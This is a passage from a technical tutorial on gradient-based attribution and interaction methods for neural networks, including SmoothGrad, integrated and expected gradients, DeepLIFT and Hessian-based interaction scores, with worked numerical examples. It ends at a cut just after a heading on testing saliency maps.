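The derivative of 0 at $x = 2$ correctly describes sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a small change in $x$. Attribution measures how much each input contributed to the difference between this output and the output at a reference input, called the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the output rose from 0 to 1 and $x$ was the only input, so its attribution should be 1.

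Ranking inputs by their derivatives can give the opposite order from ranking them by their contributions to the output, even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of investing $x_1$ and $x_2$ dollars in two investments that grow to a total of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ in ten years. An investor with one more dollar should put it in the second investment, because the derivatives are 1.05 and 10. But if the investor put in \$100,000 and \$1,000, the first investment contributes \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000.

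Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives "local" attributions and the contributions "global" ones. Both kinds describe a single case, whereas a global measure such as the EAD averages over many cases.

### Gradient times input

The simplest way to turn a derivative into a contribution is to multiply it by the input's value:

$$x_d\,\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_d}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They found it made saliency maps much clearer. Like the plain gradient, it takes one backward pass. For the two investments, it gives exactly \$105,000 and \$10,000.

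In a nonlinear model, the estimate can be far off. In the saturated example, it is 2 × 0 = 0, no better than the gradient. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, it is 3 × 6 = 18, but setting $x$ to zero would lower the output by only 9.

Multiplying the derivative by the input value gives a score that doesn't depend on the size of the input's units, but does depend on where its scale places zero. Switching from kilometres to metres leaves the score unchanged because the derivative shrinks by the same factor by which the value grows. Switching from Celsius to kelvin changes it because the zero moves. If a model's output rises by 2 for each degree, a temperature of 20 °C has a score of 40. The same temperature expressed as 293.15 kelvin has a score of about 586, even though the model's prediction is the same.

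Many image formats store black as 0, so multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives black pixels a score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the map would therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognised the ball correctly. They also note that some of the extra sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since the multiplication copies its edges onto the map.

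### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues were mainly concerned with the speckle. They changed a photograph so slightly that a person could see no difference and the network still classified it correctly. Even so, the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. If the derivative at one point is partly an accident of that point, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

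$$\text{SG}_d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i)}{\partial x_d}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With many samples, this average approaches the exact derivative of a blurred version of $f$, so SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but at a coarser scale. As with the AED, slopes of opposite sign cancel.

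In the example, the derivative is 1 wherever the noisy input falls below 1 and 0 elsewhere. At $x = 2$ with $\sigma = 1$, the noisy input falls below 1 when the noise is below −1. This has a probability of about 0.16, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. It gives 0.02 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.31 for $\sigma = 2$. SmoothGrad picks up the slope outside the flat region only if the noise is large enough to move some inputs below 1.

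The analyst has to choose the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of samples. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples, which require 50 backward passes. With 50 samples, the estimate of 0.16 in the example would typically be off by about 0.05.

Noise can also push inputs beyond their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such samples and puts their share at up to 12.6%. If valid inputs in the example ran from 0 to 2, more than half of the noisy copies would fall outside that range.

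Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than the plain gradient's in a sample of 200 images. They acknowledged, however, that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case removing it would make the map less accurate. A cleaner map does not show whether this is the case, and researchers have devised separate tests for it.

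### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues addressed saturation by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline $\mathbf{x}'$ to the input $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\text{IG}_d(\mathbf{x}) = (x_d - x'_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_d}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all inputs move together in a straight line. The method averages the derivative along this line and multiplies the average by the distance the input moved. In the example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1.

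The result equals the total change in output, and this is a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_{d=1}^{D} \text{IG}_d(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}').$$

This property follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the derivatives multiplied by the distances add up to the rate at which the output changes with $\alpha$, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Gradient times input lacks this property. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (2, 3), it assigns 6 to each input, which sums to 12, although the output is 6. Integrated gradients from the origin assign 3 to each input.

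Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, computing a gradient at each. In the example, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Completeness means the attributions should sum to the actual change in output, so the analyst can compare the two and add steps if they differ. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the two within 5%, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

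The method has helped find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that, in a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. A flaw in the architecture made the network treat such atoms alike.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, borrowed from economics, switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time and averages the resulting changes in output over all orders, which gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

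They nevertheless argued that only the straight line meets a few reasonable requirements. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove uniqueness from other sets of requirements, one of which combines completeness and linearity with two further conditions. These proofs help an analyst who accepts the requirements, but the analyst still has to choose which requirements to accept.

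One number per input also cannot fully describe how inputs interact. Completeness concerns replacing all inputs at once. In the product example, replacing $x_1$ alone by 0 lowers the output by 6, twice its attribution. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the attribution methods they studied can be right for groups of inputs of every size unless the model is linear. Methods that use second derivatives, such as integrated Hessians, can score the interaction between inputs.

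Correlated predictors also remain a problem. In the earlier example of two tape measures, suppose both read 180 cm and the baseline is 170 cm for each. The attributions are 30 and 0 for $3x_1$, but 100 and −70 for $10x_1 - 7x_2$. Both pairs add up to 30, so completeness cannot be used to choose between them.

### What should the baseline be?

In the saturated example, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1, a baseline of 1 gives 0, and a baseline of −1 gives 2. All three are correct, because each compares the input with a different baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the baseline as "not a benign implementation detail".

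Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and also conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image. The score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope.

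A baseline of zero can hide important features, because zero can itself be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that predicts high risk when blood sugar is very low. For a patient with a level of 0 and a baseline of 0, the factor $x_d - x'_d$ is zero, so blood sugar receives no attribution for the high predicted risk. Similarly, with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in an image receive no attribution.

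The same article compares several alternatives for images:

- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail in a way that people find natural, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- The valid image farthest from the photograph avoids blind spots, but it contains a lot of information about the original.
- Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and disappear from the map.

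For tables of measurements, the average case is a common baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses it on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion whose states trace two lobes. All three variables received little importance near the centre and more on the lobes, partly because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline. The study also warns that an average state may never occur in reality, but it counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes clear which question is being asked. A doctor asking why a patient's predicted risk is higher than a healthy person's needs a different baseline from one asking why it has risen since last year.

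### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing a single baseline by drawing baselines at random from the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{EG}_d(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}' \sim \mathcal{D},\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_d - x'_d)\,\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_d}\right].$$

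Each sample needs one baseline, one random position on the line and one gradient. The attributions now add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. If the training inputs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average output is 0.75 and the attribution at $x = 2$ is 0.25. Integrated gradients gives a larger attribution of 1. The attribution is smaller here because most of the training inputs also have high outputs.

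The analyst now chooses a distribution of baselines instead of a single baseline. If the baselines are drawn from a normal distribution around the input, the formula closely resembles SmoothGrad, except that it multiplies each gradient by a displacement. In the example with $\sigma = 1$, it gives 0.08, which is the difference between the output at 2 and the average output nearby. SmoothGrad gives 0.16, which is a slope.

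Erion and colleagues compared the methods on 18 benchmark scores for synthetic data with correlated inputs. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, mostly by small margins. In one case, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10.

The larger practical gain from expected gradients is speed during training. Some researchers penalise a network during training if its attributions look implausible, for example if neighbouring pixels get very different scores. With expected gradients, this can take just one extra gradient per training step, whereas integrated gradients can make training up to 30 times slower. In one image experiment, the penalty made a network more robust to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%.

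The table compares the methods on the example. The scores answer different questions, so a higher one is not a better one.

| Method | Score at $x = 2$ | Gradients needed | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | the output to differentiate |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | zero point of each input |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.16 | about 50 | noise level, number of samples |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 20 to 300 | baseline, path, number of steps |
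| Expected gradients, baselines from 0 to 2 | 0.25 | one per sample, often 100 or so | distribution of baselines, number of samples |

### Other paths and other weights

Integrated gradients remain the most widely used method of this family, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), and much recent work modifies them. Some of this work replaces the straight-line path from baseline to input, which passes through dimmed images unlike anything in the training data. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists many alternatives. Guided integrated gradients change the pixels with small gradients first, blur integrated gradients gradually sharpen a blurred image, and manifold methods use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic.

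Any smooth path from the baseline to the input preserves completeness, so completeness cannot be used to choose among them. With a single input variable, the path does not affect the result. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$, however, moving $x_1$ first gives all the credit to $x_2$, and moving $x_2$ first gives it all to $x_1$.

Another modification keeps the line but weights some parts of it more heavily. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) multiplies the gradient at position $\alpha$ by a weight $g(\alpha)$. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws baselines at random from the line itself and shows that this amounts to a weight that grows from 0 to 1 on the way to the input. Such weights generally break completeness. With evenly drawn baselines, the score in the example falls from 1 to 0.25, leaving 0.75 of the change in output unassigned,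 because the output rises only in the first half of the line, where the weight is small.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, instead changed how each step's increase in output is divided among the inputs. They wanted maps that stay nearly the same when someone adds invisible noise to an image. If $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th of $K$ points on the path and $g_d^{(k)}$ the derivative there, the attribution is

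$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_d^{(k)}\left[f(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}) - f(\mathbf{x}^{(k-1)})\right], \qquad w_d^{(k)} = \frac{\exp\left((g_d^{(k)})^2/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau\right)}.$$

The weights at each step add up to 1, so completeness still holds. A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the inputs with the steepest slopes, and a high one divides it almost equally. Myana and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to $1/\tau$, on the part of the instability due to changing weights.

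The method was tested on 11 image networks with 200 steps per image, which takes about as much computation as integrated gradients. On average, its maps were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method and located objects about 24% better. In tests that delete or restore pixels in order of importance, its average lead was only 0.44%.

Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a very high $\tau$ gives every pixel the same score whatever the image shows. The better localisation is evidence that the tested maps retained more information than such a uniform map. But the formula gives some credit even to inputs that the model ignores, which integrated gradients never do. Suppose the saturated example has a second input with no effect on the output. With $\tau = 3$, which worked well across several of the image networks, the first input gets 0.58 and the second gets 0.42. With $\tau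 = 0.1$, the second gets almost nothing. A suitable $\tau$ thus depends on the size of the model's gradients, and Myana and colleagues choose it by experiment.

### Changing the gradient itself

Some methods alter the backward pass. DeepLIFT, a 2016 method by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the value of every unit in the network with its value at a baseline. It replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example, a single backward pass gives a slope of 0.5 and an attribution of 1. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is a good, fast approximation to integrated gradients, except in networks that multiply units together.

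The drawback of this saving is that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that both compute $\max(0, x_1 - 1 - x_2)$ for non-negative inputs but arrange the steps differently. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network and 2 and −1 for the other. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both, because they use only true derivatives of the function.

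Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, soften the ReLUs during the backward pass only. An ordinary ReLU passes on the full gradient if its input $z$ is positive and blocks it otherwise. Their version can pass on a fraction $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is a temperature. In the saturated example $z = -1$, so with $\tau = 1$ the fraction and the score are both 0.16. For a single ReLU, SmoothGrad computes exactly the same value by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. In a deep network the two methods match only approximately, because the match depends on nearby units varying independently.

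*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reaches a similar softened gate in a different way. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace paths from the output to the inputs. The ordinary gradient corresponds to one equilibrium of this game, and adding some noise to the players' decisions softens the ReLUs.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their replacement on 1,000 photographs and three networks, and it outperformed the corresponding gradient method in 46 of 60 comparisons. But the softened scores can depend on how a network implements its function. Rewriting the example as $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, 2 - 2x)$ leaves every output unchanged but doubles the ReLU's input to −2, which lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.02. Satkiewicz and colleagues motivate the rule for ReLUs that follow a normalisation layer, which limits such differences in scale. In a network without one, an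 analyst would have to set the temperature separately for each layer.

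## What do second derivatives show about interactions?

At the point (2, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign 3 to each predictor for both the product $x_1x_2$ and the sum $1.5x_1 + x_2$. However, raising $x_1$ by one always adds 1.5 to the sum, but adds the current value of $x_2$ to the product. Second derivatives show this difference because they measure how the slope for one predictor changes as another changes.

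### The Hessian

The Hessian of $f$ is the $D \times D$ matrix of its second derivatives:

$$H_{de}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\partial^2 f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_d\,\partial x_e}.$$

An entry off the diagonal is a cross-derivative, the rate at which the slope for $x_d$ changes as $x_e$ rises. A diagonal entry is the curvature in one predictor, the rate at which its slope changes as that same predictor rises. Two simple functions separate them:

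$$x_1x_2:\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad x_1^2 + x_2^2:\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction even though it has no curvature in either predictor. The sum of squares $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is curved in both predictors, but moving $x_1$ from 1 to 2 adds 3 at every value of $x_2$, so there is no interaction.

If the cross-derivative of two predictors is zero everywhere, the slope for $x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, so a given change in $x_1$ has the same effect at every $x_2$. The function then has the form $a(x_1) + b(x_2)$. With more predictors, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, write the function as the sum of one function that does not depend on $x_1$ and another that does not depend on $x_2$. A zero at a single point does not rule out an interaction. For example, the cross-derivative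 of $x_1^2x_2^2$ is zero at the origin but nonzero wherever both predictors are nonzero.

For a smooth function, adding up the cross-derivative over a rectangle gives a difference of differences:

$$\int_{a_1}^{b_1}\!\!\int_{a_2}^{b_2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\,dx_2\,dx_1 = \left[f(b_1,b_2) - f(a_1,b_2)\right] - \left[f(b_1,a_2) - f(a_1,a_2)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the effect of moving $x_1$ when $x_2$ is high, minus its effect when $x_2$ is low. It needs no derivatives, so it also works for decision trees and yes/no predictors.

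Whether two predictors interact depends on how the analyst defines them. With $u = x_1 + x_2$ and $v = x_1 - x_2$, the product $x_1x_2$ becomes $(u^2 - v^2)/4$, which has no interaction between $u$ and $v$. Changing a predictor's units only rescales the cross-derivative. To compare pairs, analysts can multiply each cross-derivative by the standard deviations of its two predictors.

### One score per pair

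Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, average cross-derivatives over the data in two ways, which mirror the EAD and the AED:

$$\text{EAH}_{de} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \left|H_{de}(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})\right|, \qquad \text{AEH}_{de} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N H_{de}(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})\right|.$$

The expected absolute Hessian (EAH) averages the absolute values of the cross-derivative, while the absolute expected Hessian (AEH) averages the cross-derivative first and then takes the absolute value. For $f = x_1^2x_2$, the cross-derivative is $2x_1$. If $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the EAH is 1, but the AEH is 0 because positive and negative interactions cancel. Friedman and Popescu instead average the squared cross-derivative. Paananen and colleagues extend the absolute cross-derivative to predictive distributions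 with a measure called R-sens2.

Cancellation can also help, because a fitted model almost never has a cross-derivative of exactly zero, even for predictors that don't interact in reality. The EAH adds up these small errors, while in the AEH many of them cancel, along with some real interactions. As a compromise, Cui and colleagues divide the cases into $M$ groups of similar cases, compute the AEH within each group and average the results, weighted by group size. The result equals the AEH if there is only one group and the EAH if every case is its own group. In the example, splitting the cases at $x_1 = 0$ is enough to recover the full score of 1.

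Cui and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the error in this group score is at most proportional to the model's prediction error. The rectangle formula shows why larger groups reduce the possible error. Suppose the cases are spread evenly over a square of side $w$, and every prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the true function. The average cross-derivative is the difference of differences at the corners divided by $w^2$, so its error is at most $4\varepsilon/w^2$. As the group shrinks towards a single case, this bound grows without limit and becomes useless.

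### Finding interactions with a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights. Cui and colleagues approximated it with dropout, which switches off random units so that each run amounts to a different draw of the weights. They used a linear regression to model the separate effects of the predictors, so that the network could mainly model interactions. They computed the group score for many draws and counted a pair as interacting if the interval within two standard deviations of the mean score excluded zero.

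In simulated data with eight predictors and seven interacting pairs, the method with 11 groups ranked the true pairs higher on average than three alternatives did. It did almost as well as a regression that used the correct formulas for the interactions. The AEH missed two symmetric interactions because their positive and negative second derivatives cancelled out, and the EAH did not reject any false interactions.

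Cui and colleagues then shuffled the outcomes of three real datasets 500 times each, so that any interaction a method found was false. The table gives the percentage of pairs wrongly found significant with each score. A well-calibrated 95% interval should give about 5%.

| Score | Bike rentals | Energy use of buildings | House prices in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEH | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Group score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
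| EAH | 21% | 8.9% | 100% |

An EAH averages absolute values, so it is positive in every draw, even if it contains only noise. When the draws agree closely, the interval excludes zero and the pair looks significant. An EAH is therefore better suited to ranking pairs than to testing whether an interaction exists. The group score is much safer for testing, although its error rate on the housing data is still almost twice the intended rate.

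On the original data, the strongest interactions were plausible. Longitude and latitude interact in predicting house prices, and bike rentals peak at different hours on working and non-working days. The AEH could not detect the bike interaction. On the energy data, which had only about 600 cases, two methods that use no neural network were better at finding artificially added interactions. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a good network on so few cases.

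### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures interactions from predictions alone. It uses partial dependence, which is the average prediction when the analyst sets one or two predictors to chosen values in every case and leaves the others as they are. Let $F_d$, $F_e$ and $F_{de}$ be the partial dependence on $x_d$, on $x_e$ and on both, each shifted to have mean zero. Then

$$H_{de}^2 = \frac{\sum_n \left[F_{de}(x_d^{(n)}, x_e^{(n)}) - F_d(x_d^{(n)}) - F_e(x_e^{(n)})\right]^2}{\sum_n F_{de}(x_d^{(n)}, x_e^{(n)})^2}.$$

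The H-statistic is the fraction of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects cannot reproduce. For independent predictors spread evenly between −1 and 1, it is 1 for $x_1x_2$ but only 1/7 for $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, while the EAH is 1 for both. Because the H-statistic is relative to the pair's total effect, a pair that barely affects the predictions can still score highly. To avoid this, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model instead.

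The H-statistic works for tree-based models, whose derivatives can't be used to detect interactions, but it takes a lot of computation. With $N$ cases, calculating it directly requires about $N^2$ predictions per pair of variables, or a million for 1,000 cases. The EAH requires second derivatives at only $N$ points.

Both measures are unreliable when predictors are correlated. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same people's heights, measured with two tape measures and standardised. The formulas $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ then give nearly the same predictions, but the EAH and the H-statistic are both 0 for the first and about 1 for the second. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious and modify how they grow their trees to discourage them.

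To estimate how large the H-statistic gets by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions and add its shuffled errors to its predictions to create artificial outcomes. They then fit a model that allows interactions to these outcomes and recompute the statistic. In a test with 100 predictors, comparing the original statistics with these chance values correctly identified the five predictors that interacted and found no evidence of interactions for the next five.

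### Integrated Hessians

To explain a single prediction, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply integrated gradients twice. The attribution of predictor $d$ is itself a function of the inputs, so one can ask how much predictor $e$ contributed to it. For two different predictors, the answer is

$$\Gamma_{de}(\mathbf{x}) = (x_d - x'_d)(x_e - x'_e)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha\beta(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_d\,\partial x_e}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

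The diagonal term $\Gamma_{dd}$ is what remains of predictor $d$'s attribution after subtracting its interactions. The entries sum to the change in output from the baseline, so the method inherits completeness.

Integrated Hessians distinguish the sum $1.5x_1 + x_2$ from the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3). For the sum, the diagonal terms are both 3 and the interaction is zero, while for the product all four entries are 1.5. Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal terms main effects, but that name can mislead. The diagonal terms make up half of the product's output, even though the product is purely an interaction and moving either input alone from the baseline does not change the output.

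*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the Shapley–Taylor index, a score from game theory, as a discrete approximation to integrated Hessians. The two differ in this example because the Shapley–Taylor index assigns the entire output of 6 to the pair. The sign of an integrated Hessian seems easier to interpret than its exact share of the output.

Janizek and colleagues show why the sign of an interaction is useful, using a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs off as the baseline, integrated gradients give the same attributions for "both on" as for "both off". Integrated Hessians show a negative interaction when both are on. The ordinary Hessian is zero in all four cases because the network is saturated at those inputs.

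They also ranked interactions in simulated data, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model to see how quickly its error rose. Integrated Hessians beat the ordinary Hessian and two methods based on network structure. A sampled version of another game-theoretic score, the Shapley interaction index, was competitive but far slower, taking an estimated 1,000 hours for 500 predictors.

Integrated Hessians can add to ordinary attributions by showing how features interact. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model, correctly classified "this movie was not bad" as positive, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network misclassified the sentence as negative and had mostly learned negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". In a model of leukaemia drugs, the method found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin,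 which agreed with separate experimental data.

### Networks with no curvature

A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. For example, $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 if either is 0 and the other is at most 1. The inputs interact, but the cross-derivative is zero on both sides of the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and undefined on it, so the EAH is zero. Averaging Hessians over noisy copies of the input still gives zero, because almost every copy has a Hessian of zero.

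Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve that requires no retraining:

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

A smaller $\beta$ rounds off the corner more and so approximates the ReLU less closely. In the example, the cross-derivative at (1, 1) is 0.0005 for $\beta = 10$ and 0.20 for $\beta = 1$. The stronger smoothing reveals the interaction but also raises the output from 1 to 1.31. Integrated Hessians are less sensitive to the choice of $\beta$ because their path from (0, 0) crosses the crease, and they give an interaction of 0.17 even with $\beta = 10$.

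Smoothing every unit separately can distort the result in a deep network. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the whole function instead, by averaging it over Gaussian noise around the input as SmoothGrad does. They show that gradients are enough to estimate the Hessian of this blurred function:

$$H^{\text{smooth}}_{de}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon_d}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon})}{\partial x_e}\right], \qquad \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

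If the slope for $x_e$ tends to be larger when the noise raises $x_d$, the two variables interact positively. In the example at (1, 1), the result is 0.22 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.02 for $\sigma = 0.25$, so the analyst must still choose how wide a neighbourhood to examine.

Torop and colleagues tested how well the estimated slopes and second derivatives predicted a network's output near an image. Their estimates had a lower error than SoftPlus in all 18 settings, although they tried only three noise levels for their own method and more than 100 values of $\beta$ for SoftPlus. In one setting with small colour photographs, adding the second derivatives cut SmoothGrad's mean squared error from 0.013 to 0.001. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) describes another approach, which trains a separate network to predict the original network's gradients.

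### The number of pairs

Twenty predictors form 190 pairs. For a model whose input is a colour photograph with 150,528 predictors, the Hessian has about 23 billion entries and would need roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

Software can avoid building the whole matrix by computing Hessian-vector products. For a vector $\mathbf{v}$ that stays fixed,

$$H\mathbf{v} = \nabla\left(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\nabla f\right),$$

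so the software computes the gradient, combines it with $\mathbf{v}$ into one number and differentiates again. This costs only a small multiple of a gradient. If $\mathbf{v}$ is 1 for one predictor and 0 for the rest, the product is that predictor's row of the Hessian, with its interactions with all the others. The full matrix takes $D$ such products per case, which is easy for 20 predictors and impractical for a photograph. A vector with several non-zero entries tests a whole group at once, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

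In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) compute only selected rows of the Hessian. They divide an image into regions, start from the pixel with the highest integrated gradient in a region, and add pixels whose cross-derivative with it exceeds a threshold. If the set is still too small, they repeat the search from the strongest partner. Because they found SoftPlus too noisy, they used a different smooth activation function. They use the Hessian only to find the sets, because it can vanish where the network saturates, and then score the sets with a separate method based on gradients along a path.

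On four types of image network, the resulting maps were sparser and more faithful to the model than those of existing interaction methods. But the search keeps only positive cross-derivatives above the threshold, so it misses pixels that weaken each other's effect. Linking interacting pairs into a larger group also doesn't show that the whole group interacts. For example, every pair interacts in $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3$, but there is no three-way interaction. Testing for a three-way interaction requires a third derivative. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) extends integrated Hessians to triples by applying the attribution step a third time, which further increases the number of combinations.

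### Interactions depend on the output scale

In a logistic model with logit $x_1 + x_2$, the logit has a cross-derivative of zero, but the probability $p$ does not:

$$\frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, $p$ is 0.88 and the cross-derivative is about −0.08. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if $x_2 = 0$, but only from 0.73 to 0.88 if $x_2 = 1$, because the probability is already closer to 1. At $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, the cross-derivative is +0.08. Raising $x_1$ by one always multiplies the odds by 2.72.

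Economists have argued over which scale to use. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, pointed out that the coefficient of a product term $x_1x_2$ in a logit or probit model does not give the interaction in the probability and can have the opposite sign. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, recommend using the cross-derivative of the probability instead. They report that none of 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models interpreted the coefficient correctly.

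Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, replied that statistical tests of these effects are not necessarily informative and suggested ways to examine them without testing. When a reviewer called the cross-derivative the "only" way to test an interaction, Gelman (2013) answered that no single summary fully describes a nonlinear function. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that the coefficient does measure an interaction, but on the odds-ratio scale. *Stata tip 134* (2019) shows that the two scales can lead to starkly different conclusions and advises reporting both unless there is a theoretical reason to prefer one.

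That advice seems sound, though the purpose of the analysis often determines which scale to use. A health service estimating how many extra illnesses two risk factors cause together needs probabilities, while a researcher asking whether the model contains anything beyond two separate contributions to the logit needs the logit.

The choice of scale also matters for neural networks. If $g$ is the logit of a two-class ReLU network, its cross-derivative is zero almost everywhere, but that of the probability is

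$$p(1-p)(1-2p)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_e}.$$

The Hessian of the probability is therefore non-zero even without smoothing. But it contains only the logit's two first derivatives and the curvature of the logistic function, so it would be the same if the logit were additive.

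## Do gradient explanations reflect what a model relies on?

Software can compute a network's derivatives almost exactly, but people who look at a saliency map usually want to know which parts of the image the network relied on. Nobody knows which parts those are for a large network, so researchers test the maps indirectly. They randomize the network's weights, remove the highlighted pixels, or make changes that barely affect the predictions, and then check how the map or the predictions respond.

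### Scrambling the network

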